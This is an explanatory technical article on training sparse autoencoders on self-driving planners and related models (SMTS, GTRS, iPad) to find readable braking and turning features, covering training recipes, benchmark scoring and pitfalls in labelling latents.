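# Sparse autoencoders on driving and video models: finding and testing readable action features

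## Driving models, video models and the search for actions inside them

Many recent self-driving systems are built around a single neural network that takes in camera images and returns a path for the car. Engineers can plot the path on a map and judge it, but the numbers the network computes to produce it are much harder to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what these internal numbers represent. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites them as a short list of active components, or latents. Researchers have trained SAEs on driving planners, traffic forecasters, video models and robot controllers, and have reported latents that track speed, turning and braking.

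In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to turn the green traffic lights in a front-camera picture red, then ran their planner on both versions, keeping all other inputs the same. The planner selected a path that moves forward when the lights were green and a full stop when they were red, so the edit must have changed something inside the planner. One internal quantity might stand for "brake", which an engineer could then read and test, or the change might be spread over hundreds of numbers that mean little individually.

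### What goes in and what comes out

The planner in this example is end-to-end, meaning that it maps sensor data directly to a driving decision, without hand-built stages for detecting objects or predicting traffic. Its inputs are the camera picture, the ego history and the route intent. The ego history is the recent positions, velocities and accelerations of the ego vehicle (the car that the model drives), sampled four times a second over four seconds. The route intent is a command to go left, straight or right. From these inputs, the planner computes 50 trajectory proposals, each a candidate path for the next five seconds. It estimates how far each proposal will lie from the path that the car in the recording then took, and selects the one with the lowest estimate.

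*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) studies two planners that get their candidate paths in other ways. GTRS scores the paths in a predefined vocabulary, with a separate output for each criterion, such as collisions or traffic lights. iPad refines a set of its own proposals step by step.

The inputs other than the camera also contain information about the car's actions. If the car has begun to brake, its ego history includes a negative acceleration. In the Waymo dataset that Gagvani and colleagues used, the route command is based on where the car later went. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, built it by comparing the car's position with the route it drove over the following ten seconds. The command contains no speed information, so it can't indicate braking directly, but cars usually slow somewhat when they turn.

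A motion forecaster predicts where road users will go. It typically works from a map of the lanes and from tracks (the recent positions of each car, cyclist and pedestrian) rather than from pixels, so another system must first find the objects. Unless the map data include the state of the traffic lights, a forecaster can infer a red light only from how the surrounding traffic behaves. It returns several possible futures. Xu and colleagues used one such model, Wayformer, to produce up to 64 candidate paths for a given moment. *Words in Motion* (2024) searches inside such forecasters for directions that separate opposite kinds of motion.

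A self-supervised video encoder learns from clips without human labels, usually by predicting hidden parts of a clip. It cuts the clip into patches and returns a vector of numbers for each. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, describe the same arrangement for still images, where a separate decoder turns the patch vectors into an answer, such as the species of a bird. The encoder alone may well represent motion, but it doesn't output steering or braking commands.

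A vision-language-action policy controls a robot by turning camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, such as moving an arm or opening a gripper. Some driving models are built similarly. Xu and colleagues list several that start from a pretrained vision-language model, take in camera images and the ego state, and output the car's future positions as text.

### Neurons, superposition and dictionaries

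All four kinds of model compute in layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that a model holds at one layer and position for one input. In the planner of Gagvani and colleagues, the activation of interest has 384 entries. It starts as a mixture of ego history and route intent. Four successive blocks then add information from the image, and the planner bases all 50 proposals on the result.

Searching the 384 entries for one that rises whenever the car brakes often fails, because a single entry, or neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a language-model neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. In a driving model, a polysemantic neuron might respond to wet roads, parked buses and left turns, so an engineer could learn very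 little from its value.

The best-known explanation is the superposition hypothesis, according to which a network represents each meaningful property, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and fits in more features than the space has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates the effect in a network with five features and two dimensions. When the features are usually all present, the network represents only the two most important. When each feature is rare, it can represent all five by spacing their directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature at full strength then adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the outputs for its two neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the outputs for the other two. The network removes this interference by adding a modest negative offset to each output and then setting negative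 outputs to zero. Features are confused only when two occur together, which seldom happens when each is rare.

A driving model has many rare features to store, such as a flock of birds on the road or a police officer directing traffic. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. Braking is both frequent and safety-critical, so if the argument holds, it may be one of the easier features to find.

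Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. When features point in directions that do not line up with the neurons, each neuron mixes several features, even if the space has enough dimensions for all of them. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats polysemanticity and superposition as related but distinct, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that dictionary methods can recover readable features where there is no superposition.

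On either account, it makes sense to look for the directions themselves. An SAE encodes an activation as a list of latents, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction for each active latent. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training rewards accurate rebuilding from few active latents. If the network composes each activation from a few directions out of a large set, researchers hope this training will lead the SAE to learn the same set, but that is not guaranteed. The training also makes no reference to braking or any other human concept, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each latent means, if anything.

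The method came to driving from language models. In 2023 a team at Anthropic recovered readable features from a one-layer transformer, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the work to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They judged a label by whether the concept is reliably present when the latent is active, and whether changing the latent changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way. These are separate tests, of co-occurrence and of cause, and a latent can pass one and fail the other.

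### Four things that "braking feature" can mean

It is fairly clear what "the concept is present" means for text about the Golden Gate Bridge, but not for an action. If a latent activates in scene after scene where cars brake, at least four different facts could explain it.

The car may already be slowing (*current slowing*). A latent could detect this from the ego history without camera input.

*Called-for slowing* means that the scene contains a reason to slow, such as a red light ahead, whether or not the car has started to brake or the planner will respond.

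The planner may be about to select a slower path. A safety engineer usually wants to find this *planned slowing* because it directly affects what the car does next. The planner can be wrong to slow, for example when it brakes for a shadow.

Finally, a person watching the clip might describe it as braking. *Described braking* depends on what the viewer notices. That may be the brake lights of the car in front, or a car that is standing at a red light and so is not decelerating.

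In ordinary recordings the four occur together, because competent drivers slow down at red lights and anyone watching would say so. Looking at the scenes that activate a latent most strongly therefore cannot distinguish them. For the Waymo dataset, Xu and colleagues told their labellers to pick, as the critical moment of a scene, a frame in which the car had already started to react, typically the point where braking begins. Current slowing and called-for slowing therefore tend to coincide by design at the moments that experts graded. The same experts took points off for unnecessary braking, which presupposes that a car can brake when it doesn't need to.

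To tell whether a latent represents current slowing, slowing the scene calls for, or slowing the planner has chosen, we need cases where these differ. In the edited traffic light example, the ego history stayed the same, so a latent that changed could not have represented current slowing. But the scene's demand and the planner's choice changed together, so the edit alone doesn't show which of them the latent follows. One of the failures Gagvani and colleagues list is more useful here. The editor added a clearly visible stop sign, but the planned path became only slightly shorter. A latent whose activation rose sharply in that scene would look more like a feature for called-for slowing than for planned slowing.

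Motzkus and Bernhard make a related distinction between what is present in a scene and why it matters for the decision. In GTRS, they found that latents for a car ahead also influence the traffic-light score, presumably because cars queue at lights. Their effect on the output partly justifies calling these latents "traffic light" features, but they respond to the car ahead rather than to the light.

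Not all four meanings apply to every model. A video encoder has no plan, so planned slowing applies only once someone attaches a decoder that outputs actions. In a robot policy, the same four meanings apply to other actions, such as grasping. The gripper may already be closing, the object may be in position for a grasp, the policy may be about to command one, or a viewer may say "grasping".

### Scoring a driving model

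Claims that a latent affects driving also depend on how researchers measure driving. In open-loop evaluation, the model proposes a path from recorded data, and its choice doesn't affect what it receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, each choice affects the next input. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) uses HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds real scenes in three dimensions, moves the car according to the planner's output, and lets the surrounding vehicles react.

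Open-loop tests take few resources and use real images, but they miss compounding errors because a planner that drifts half a metre to the left never has to recover. A planner can also score well on them by using a shortcut. Xu and colleagues note that on nuScenes, an older driving dataset, extrapolating the car's past motion gives strong results without any camera image. A planner that relied on this shortcut could have a good latent for current slowing but barely represent red lights.

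The standard open-loop measure is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and the recorded positions:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t - y_t\rVert_2$$

Here $\hat{y}_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $y_t$ is the position the human-driven or autonomous car reached. On the Waymo end-to-end dataset, a five-second path at four positions a second gives $T = 20$. ADE treats the recorded path as the only right answer. If the recorded car passed a stopped van and the predicted path stops behind it, ADE counts metres of error for a choice that may be perfectly safe.

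Xu and colleagues therefore added a Rater Feedback Score. Experts grade three different paths for each scene from 0 to 10, and a prediction that stays within a set distance of one of these paths gets that path's grade. Outside that distance the score drops steeply, but never below 4. Across 19 submissions to their leaderboard, the rater score agreed only mildly with displacement error. One model, WayNet, had among the lowest displacement errors but a rater score well below most others.

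NAVSIM, the other benchmark that matters for this work, scores planned paths by rules instead of distance. Its second version uses the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), which *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) computes from nine parts. The planner outputs a four-second path, a simple vehicle model follows it, and the benchmark checks the result.

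| Part | What it checks | Role in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collisions (NC) | The car causes no collision; hitting a static object costs less | Multiplier |
| Drivable area (DAC) | The whole car stays on drivable ground | Multiplier |
| Driving direction (DDC) | The car does not drive the wrong way | Multiplier |
| Traffic lights (TLC) | The car obeys signals | Multiplier |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, relative to a safe upper bound | Weight 5 |
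| Time to collision (TTC) | A safety margin remains if speed and heading stay constant | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping (LK) | The car does not stray from the lane centre for long | Weight 2 |
| History comfort (HC) | The path continues smoothly from recent motion | Weight 2 |
| Extended comfort (EC) | Successive plans agree in acceleration and jerk | Weight 2 |

Before a filter that Cao and colleagues apply, the score is

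$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The filter cancels a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, such as by briefly crossing into the opposite lane to get around an obstacle. The full benchmark then repeats the test from nearby positions, using synthetic camera views rendered in advance, and multiplies the two results. This captures part of what a closed-loop test would show. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost zero for displacement error. But the comparison left out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort, which the simulator could not score, so it did not test the part of the benchmark most relevant to stopping at a red light.

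Published EPDMS scores are not always comparable. Some papers report them on a scale from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 100. *DriveFuture* (2026) separately marks scores that predate a correction to the human filter. Cao and colleagues discourage single-stage results on the older test set, which are not comparable with results from the full benchmark.

The formula penalizes running a red light much more than stopping at a green one. A planner that runs a red light scores zero for the scene, unless the human driver ran it too. A planner that stands still at a green light loses at most the progress term, so it keeps at least 11/16 of the score (about 0.69) if all its other terms are perfect. A change to a latent that made a planner more cautious everywhere could therefore raise its average EPDMS even if the latent had nothing to do with traffic lights.

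## Training a sparse dictionary on a driving model

To build an SAE for a planner, researchers choose an activation vector inside the network, run the planner over many recorded scenes with its weights fixed, and train the SAE on the stored vectors. The resulting dictionary can only describe information that reaches the chosen point in the network.

Motzkus and Bernhard give three criteria for choosing the vector to train the dictionary on. It should summarise all the planner's inputs, not just the camera, and the planner should base its decision on it. It should also be of moderate size, such as 256 entries. Like Gagvani and colleagues, they chose a vector late in the network. Gagvani and colleagues' planner computes one such vector for the whole scene, whereas Motzkus and Bernhard's planners compute one for every candidate path.

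### SMTS: one vector for the whole scene

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner, the Simple Monocular Trajectory Scorer (SMTS). A pretrained image network, which they left unchanged, divides the front-camera picture into a grid of 32 × 32 patches and returns a vector of 384 numbers for each patch. A small trainable adapter then adjusts these vectors. SMTS also joins the ego history (16 past states of six numbers each) to the route intent (three numbers, one for each command), and a linear layer turns these 99 numbers into a 384-number vector called the query.

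The query then passes through four transformer blocks. In each block, attention in effect adds a weighted average of the patch vectors to the query, with larger weights for patches that match the query better. After the fourth block, a small network converts the query into 50 sequences of accelerations and turning rates, and a simple motion model converts those into paths. Gagvani and colleagues trained a separate SAE on the query after each block, but most of their analysis uses the SAE from the last block.

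The query is a good place to look for camera evidence that could affect the plan, because the camera has no other route to the 50 paths. But attention merges the patches, so a red-light latent in an SAE trained on the query doesn't show where in the picture the light is. The SAE also can't account for all of the effect of current speed on the plan, because the motion model starts every path at the car's last recorded speed, which it takes directly from the ego history rather than from the query.

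SMTS also chooses its final path after the query is complete, by scoring 50 candidates. During training, Gagvani and colleagues stopped the scoring error from changing the query, so the query was trained to support good candidate paths but not to hold information useful only for ranking them. A latent may therefore help to put a slow path among the candidates without determining whether SMTS selects it.

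### GTRS and iPad: one vector for each path

*Generalized Trajectory Scoring for End-to-end Multimodal Planning* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced GTRS, which scores large sets of candidate paths. GTRS encodes each path as a vector, and a transformer combines these vectors with information from the camera images. Separate output heads then estimate the parts of the driving score from each resulting vector. To make the scorer work on unfamiliar paths, Li and colleagues trained one version on 16,384 paths, dropping a random half at each step. They tested it on a smaller set of 8,192 paths, plus 100 that a diffusion model generated for the scene.

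iPad, which Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, built around a smaller set of adjustable proposals, keeps a separate vector for each time step of each proposal. It initialises these vectors from the car's velocity, acceleration and route command, and predicts a first set of paths from them. It then projects the four corners of the car, at each predicted position, into the camera images, gathers image information around those points, and updates the vectors. After several rounds it merges the time steps by keeping, for each entry, the largest value along the path. A small network turns the merged vector into one overall score.

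Motzkus and Bernhard attached their SAEs directly before the scoring stage in both planners. The same scene therefore gives separate sets of latents for a path that stops and a path that drives on, and comparing them can show what information the planner encodes about each option. GTRS is more informative here because its separate heads let a researcher test whether a latent affects, say, the collision estimate or the traffic-light estimate, while iPad has only the overall score.

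The disadvantage is that each vector mixes the scene with the path. Since GTRS starts from an encoding of the path, a latent could respond to any path that slows down, whatever the camera shows. Researchers who report that a "braking" latent is active in a scene therefore also need to say for which path. They usually look only at the path the planner selected, in which case scene and choice again occur together. In iPad, merging the time steps can also hide when something happens, so an obstacle one second ahead may look much like one four seconds ahead.

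### From activation to latents and back

SMTS gets one query per block from each frame, so each of its SAEs had 415,663 activations for training and 106,360 for validation. Gagvani and colleagues followed the TopK recipe that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues developed for language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). *Beyond Task Success* (2026) applies nearly the same recipe to robot policies.

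The first step is to normalise. For an activation $x$, the SAE subtracts a learned offset $b$, then subtracts the mean of the resulting entries, and divides by the length of what remains:

$$c = x - b, \qquad \tilde{x} = \frac{c - \bar{c}}{\lVert c - \bar{c}\rVert_2}$$

The offset starts at the approximate geometric median of 10,000 activations, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Encoding and decoding then take one line each:

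$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\tilde{x},\,k)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every latent a score. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero, then ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary, with one direction for each latent. Each column has length 1, so a latent's value is the distance it moves the reconstructed activation $\hat{x}$ along its direction.

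Training adjusts both matrices to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\lVert \tilde{x} - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2}{S} + \frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{\lVert r - \hat{r}\rVert_2^2}{S}$$

averaged over many activations, where $S$ is the mean squared size of the centred activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, in which $r = \tilde{x} - \hat{x}$ is what the active latents failed to rebuild, brings unused latents back into play.

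An invented example with four entries instead of 384 shows the steps. Let $x = (10, 4, 0, -4)$ and $b = (1, 1, -1, 1)$. Subtracting the offset gives $(9, 3, 1, -5)$, which has a mean of 2. Removing the mean gives $(7, 1, -1, -7)$, which has length 10, so the normalised activation is $(0.7, 0.1, -0.1, -0.7)$. Suppose the dictionary has three latents, and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

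| Latent | Direction | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 0.8 |
| Turning left | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 0.6 |
| Behind a bus | (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) | 0.0 |

With $k = 2$, the SAE keeps "slowing" and "turning left". Adding 0.8 times the "slowing" direction to 0.6 times the "turning left" direction gives $(0.7, 0.1, -0.1, -0.7)$, so the error is zero. With $k = 1$, it keeps only "slowing". The rebuilt activation is $(0.4, 0.4, -0.4, -0.4)$, and the squared error is 0.36, or 36% of the activation's squared length.

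Returning a rebuilt activation to the planner requires reversing the normalisation, here by multiplying by 10, adding 2 and adding $b$. The latents do not contain the 10 or the 2, so they would not capture urgency if a planner represented it by making the whole vector longer.

Earlier SAEs used an L1 penalty instead of a TopK step. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the latent values, and it makes many of them zero but also shrinks the others. TopK avoids the shrinkage and lets researchers set the number of active latents directly, but it applies the same number to every input, which Gao and colleagues think is probably not ideal. In the SMTS dictionary, an empty motorway and a crowded junction each get up to 24 latents, so some of the motorway's latents may be active only to fill in small details.

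TopK also makes a latent's value depend on the other latents. In the example with $k = 1$, "turning left" is zero even though its score is 0.6. If the slowing part of the activation disappeared and the turning part stayed the same, "turning left" would jump from zero to 1.0, partly because no other latent would score higher and partly because normalisation would rescale the remaining activation to length 1. A latent can therefore jump between two scenes even when the evidence for its label hasn't changed.

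### Reviving dead latents

A latent that never reaches the top $k$ doesn't affect the rebuilt activation, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can stay dead for the rest of the run. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died in their SAEs without countermeasures. With countermeasures, only 7% were dead in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4 activations.

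Their main remedy, which Gagvani and colleagues adopted, is an auxiliary loss called AuxK, the second term in the formula above. It uses the dead latents to rebuild what the active latents missed. In the example with $k = 1$, the missing part is $(0.3, -0.3, 0.3, -0.3)$, which is 0.6 times the "turning left" direction. If the "turning left" latent were dead and pointed slightly the wrong way, the auxiliary loss would rotate it toward that direction. It could then become active in scenes where the car turns without slowing.

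Motzkus and Bernhard used a simpler loss term that raises the scores of dead latents, whether or not those latents would improve the reconstruction. The term pulls a dead latent's encoder weights towards the average activation until the latent starts to reach the top $k$, after which the ordinary reconstruction error trains it.

In SMTS, a latent counted as dead after 500 training steps without activity, or about five passes through the data. Of the 384 latents in the last block's SAE, 125 were active in fewer than 0.5% of validation scenes, including 44 that were never active, and one was active in more than half. Gagvani and colleagues left these 126 out when they grouped latents into clusters, because the rare ones are active too seldom for reliable correlations and the common one reveals little about any particular scene. These reasons are sensible, but a police officer directing traffic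 could easily appear in fewer than one scene in 200, so some of the latents that matter most for safety may be among those they dropped.

### Dictionaries no wider than the activation

Separating features held in superposition requires an overcomplete dictionary, which has more latents than the activation has dimensions. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) includes this requirement in its definition of a TopK SAE. In vision, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 8,192 latents for activations with 768 dimensions, almost 11 times as many.

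The SMTS dictionary has 384 latents for a 384-entry activation, so it doesn't expand the activation. The GTRS dictionary that Motzkus and Bernhard selected doesn't appear to either. They define dictionaries as overcomplete, but this one has 256 latents, the same as the activation size they recommend. If the activation has 256 entries, their dictionaries with 64 and 128 latents are narrower than it, and only those with 1,024 are wider, by a factor of four.

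A dictionary of equal width can still be useful. Without superposition, 384 latents may be enough to find the features, even if the neurons are polysemantic. But if the planner represents more than 384 features, the dictionary can't give each one its own direction. Some features would have to share a latent, and others would be left out. Readable latents in these dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that the method has undone superposition in a planner.

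The two dictionaries also differ in sparsity. SMTS allows $k = 24$ active latents out of 384, or about 6%, while the selected GTRS dictionary allows 64 out of 256, or 25%, for each path. The larger share makes accurate reconstruction easier. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions, and in their GPT-2 tests the latents became less interpretable when $k$ reached 512 out of 768.

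Gagvani and colleagues do not report how accurately their SAEs rebuild the query, or how the planner's error changes when the rebuilt query replaces the original. They also trained each SAE with a single random seed, so it is unclear which latents a second run would find again.

### The GTRS comparison

Motzkus and Bernhard trained twelve SAEs of different sizes and designs on GTRS. Besides plain TopK SAEs, they tried Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first few latents must give a usable reconstruction alone, the first few dozen a better one, and so on up to the full set. This is meant to put general features early in the list and specific ones later.

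Archetypal SAEs require each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The dictionary is $D = XA$, where the columns of $X$ are activations and the columns of $A$ contain the weights. This keeps every direction close to situations the planner has encountered. MatryArch combines the two designs.

In the table, explained variance is the share of variation in the original activations that the rebuilt activations reproduce. The last column gives the EPDMS when GTRS scores its paths from the rebuilt activations. Without an SAE, the EPDMS is 0.524.

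| Design | Latents | k | Dead latents | Explained variance | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 64 | 16 | 7.8% | 0.965 | 0.485 |
| TopK | 128 | 32 | 8.6% | 0.981 | 0.418 |
| TopK (selected) | 256 | 64 | 0.0% | 0.995 | 0.497 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 64 | 6.9% | 0.990 | 0.510 |
| TopK | 1,024 | 128 | 4.5% | 0.992 | 0.552 |
| Matryoshka | 64 | 16 | 0.0% | 0.013 | 0.080 |
| Matryoshka | 128 | 32 | 19.5% | 0.981 | 0.441 |
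| Matryoshka | 256 | 64 | 23.8% | 0.990 | 0.494 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 64 | 9.0% | 0.990 | 0.508 |
| Matryoshka | 1,024 | 128 | 16% | 0.996 | 0.524 |
| Archetypal | 1,024 | 128 | 16.3% | 0.873 | 0.151 |
| MatryArch | 1,024 | 128 | 22.1% | 0.905 | 0.238 |

Motzkus and Bernhard selected the TopK dictionary with 256 latents. It has no dead latents and the highest explained variance of the TopK group, and its single latents track the car's speed and route command most closely. Having no dead latents is not enough by itself, since the smallest Matryoshka SAE also has none but reconstructs almost nothing.

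Apart from that failed run, the Matryoshka SAEs have more dead latents than TopK SAEs of the same size. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, also finds that Matryoshka SAEs are especially prone to dead latents, most of all when few latents can be active (small $k$). But in the GTRS results, the share of dead latents in the 1,024-latent Matryoshka SAEs rises from 9% to 16% as $k$ doubles.

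Even the TopK SAE with 64 latents explains 96.5% of the variance with at most 16 active at a time. This suggests that the vectors GTRS computes just before scoring vary mainly along a few dozen directions. That may be why Motzkus and Bernhard needed far fewer latents than researchers typically use for language models. Much of the variation could reflect differences between candidate paths. If so, an SAE could explain most of the variance by reconstructing the shape of the path well, even if it reconstructed the traffic scene less well.

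The baseline of 0.524 is higher than the 41.7 to 45.3 out of 100 that Li and colleagues report for single GTRS models on Navhard, a difficult NAVSIM test set. The setups may well differ, since Motzkus and Bernhard describe a camera input that places two time steps side by side, whereas Li and colleagues join three camera views, as does *TrajMoE* (2025), a planner based on GTRS. The scores in the table are therefore best compared with one another, not with published GTRS results.

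### Accurate reconstruction, different driving

Explained variance predicts driving performance poorly in this comparison. When the TopK dictionary grows from 64 to 128 latents, explained variance rises from 0.965 to 0.981, but EPDMS falls from 0.485 to 0.418. The selected dictionary reconstructs activations more accurately than the TopK dictionary with 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, yet its EPDMS is 0.055 lower.

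One reason is that reconstruction error weights every direction equally, while the planner may depend heavily on a few. Suppose a feature for temporary traffic lights is present in 1% of scenes and, when present, moves the activation by 0.5 along its direction. If the total variance is 1, this feature accounts for $0.5^2 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.0025$ of it. An SAE that missed the feature entirely could still explain 99.75% of the variance, more than any SAE in the table, but a planner using its reconstructions might run every temporary red light.

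Planners can also turn small errors into large ones when they choose between similar paths. If GTRS scores one path 0.81 and another 0.80, an error of 0.02 can reverse their order. Often this hardly matters because the paths are almost the same, but if one of them clips a kerb, the drivable-area term can reduce the EPDMS for that scene to zero.

Language models show a similar gap. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance lost when the activations were set to zero. The resulting model still predicted text only about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

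An SAE that rebuilt everything the planner uses would leave EPDMS at 0.524, the score without an SAE. With 1,024 latents and $k = 128$, the TopK SAE raises it to 0.552, the highest in the table, which Motzkus and Bernhard treat as an improvement. But the selected dictionary misses 0.524 by 0.027 and the larger one by 0.028, so they are about equally unfaithful on this measure. The larger one happens to change the driving in a way that raises EPDMS, perhaps by making it more cautious.

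The Matryoshka SAE that scores exactly 0.524 isn't necessarily faithful either, since improvements in some scenes can cancel out failures in others. Counting how often GTRS selects the same path with and without the SAE would be more informative. Repeated training runs would also help, because the comparison gives only one value per setting and some of the differences may be due to chance.

### When a large dictionary memorises drives

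The driving results favour 1,024 latents, but Motzkus and Bernhard chose a smaller dictionary, partly because they feared that a larger one would memorise particular scenarios. NAVSIM takes two frames per second from each driving log, so a 30-second wait at one junction could supply up to 60 nearly identical frames. It also contains recordings of the same place on different dates. A latent that recognises that junction would reduce the reconstruction error in all these frames, even if it were useless elsewhere.

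In the invented example with $k = 1$, the best of the three latents left an error of 0.36. Adding a fourth latent that points along $(0.7, 0.1, -0.1, -0.7)$ reduces the error to zero. A researcher might label this latent "slowing for a left turn", and the label might be correct. But the latent could equally represent one junction on one afternoon, and the reconstruction error would be the same.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows mathematically that if an SAE with an L1 penalty has a wide enough dictionary, one of the best possible solutions has a separate latent for every data point. In the example, "slowing" and "turning left" together incur a penalty of $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, while a single latent pointing in the same direction as the activation incurs 1.0 and rebuilds it just as well. Gao and colleagues similarly remark that an infinitely wide TopK SAE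 with $k = 1$ could rebuild everything perfectly without revealing any structure.

A dictionary of 1,024 latents is far too small to give each frame its own latent, but driving footage contains long runs of nearly identical frames, so there are far fewer distinct situations than frames. GTRS also scores the same fixed vocabulary of paths in every scene, so a latent could specialise in a small group of those paths instead of a traffic situation.

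Archetypal SAEs may be especially prone to memorisation because they build their directions from averages of recorded activations. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that these averages tend to preserve the combinations that occurred in a given scenario. This would fit the poor results in the table, but requiring every direction to be an average is also a severe restriction that could lower reconstruction quality even without memorisation.

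It is unclear how much the larger TopK dictionaries memorised. Motzkus and Bernhard penalised SAEs whose latents reveal which driving log a frame came from, but only as part of a broader score that also rewards information about speed and route. A more direct check would be to count how many driving logs activate each latent. A braking latent active in hundreds of logs could be a general feature, whereas one active in 500 frames from two logs probably reflects memorisation.

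## Matching latents with speed, turning and braking

The latents in a trained SAE are numbered but have no names. To name one, researchers compare its values with something they already understand, such as the content of the scenes that activate it, the car's measured speed, or the activity of other latents. These comparisons use ordinary recordings, so they can show what a latent co-occurs with but not whether it affects the plan.

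### Viewing the scenes that activate a latent most

The simplest method is to rank all recorded scenes by the latent's value and look at the top few. Motzkus and Bernhard did this for GTRS, and also ranked scenes by attribution, an estimate of how much the latent contributed to the selected path's score. The two rankings can differ a lot. For example, latent 162 responds to yellow road markings at left turns. In one scene it was strongly active although GTRS selected a path straight ahead, and its attribution was negative. Someone who had seen only the scenes where it was most active might well have named it "turning left", but it seems to mark places where a left turn is possible.

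Attribution is difficult for the heads that check traffic rules. The traffic-light head scores scenes highest when they contain no traffic light, so its highest-scoring scenes reveal little about lights. Motzkus and Bernhard recommend looking at the lowest-scoring scenes for such heads.

Top scenes also can't show that a label is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to pets, and the same calculation applies to driving. Suppose there are six city-street scenes. The car brakes in three, twice for a red light and once for a pedestrian, and a latent is active in exactly those three.

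| Label | Active scenes that fit the label | Fitting scenes that activate the latent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a red light | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| Braking | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| City driving | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Overlap is the number of scenes that both fit the label and activate the latent, divided by the number that do at least one of these. A person who sees only the active scenes can't tell "braking" from "city driving" when both labels fit all of them. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels, either deleting half of their positive cases at random or adding extra ones. Only five measures passed both tests, including overlap and Pearson correlation, and judging only highly activating inputs failed.

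Top scenes also don't show how often a latent stays at zero when it should be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, studied this in language models. They gave a text generator examples that activate a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and counted how many activated the latent too. Of 1,347 latents that scored well for interpretability, only 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. But the average share of new texts that activated a latent fell as dictionaries became wider.

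One known cause is feature absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one in some cases. A general braking latent might stay at zero at red lights because a latent for "braking at a red light" is active instead. An engineer who used the general latent to monitor braking would then miss braking at red lights, even though all the latent's top scenes showed a braking car. A driving version of the test could look for similar scenes in logs that did not supply the top examples.

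Looking further down the ranking helps somewhat. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) describes a classifier whose known bias was visible in examples with mid-range activation but not in the top examples.

The choice of recordings also affects what a latent appears to represent. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a neuron in a language model seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset, but the Wikipedia sentences that activated it most strongly were unrelated to song titles. The Waymo dataset used in SMTS was deliberately built from rare situations, which Xu and colleagues estimate make up less than 0.03% of driving. If the scenes that activate a latent most strongly in this dataset all show emergency stops, it may still respond to much milder braking on an ordinary commute.

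### Correlating latents with speed and acceleration

Correlation uses every scene, including those where the latent is zero. GTRS receives the ego status (velocity, acceleration and route command) as an input, so Motzkus and Bernhard expected a good dictionary to have individual latents for it. Their ego correlation score finds the best latent for each variable and averages the results:

$$\text{ego correlation} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \dots + m_n}{n}, \qquad m_v = \text{largest } |r_{\ell v}| \text{ over all latents } \ell$$

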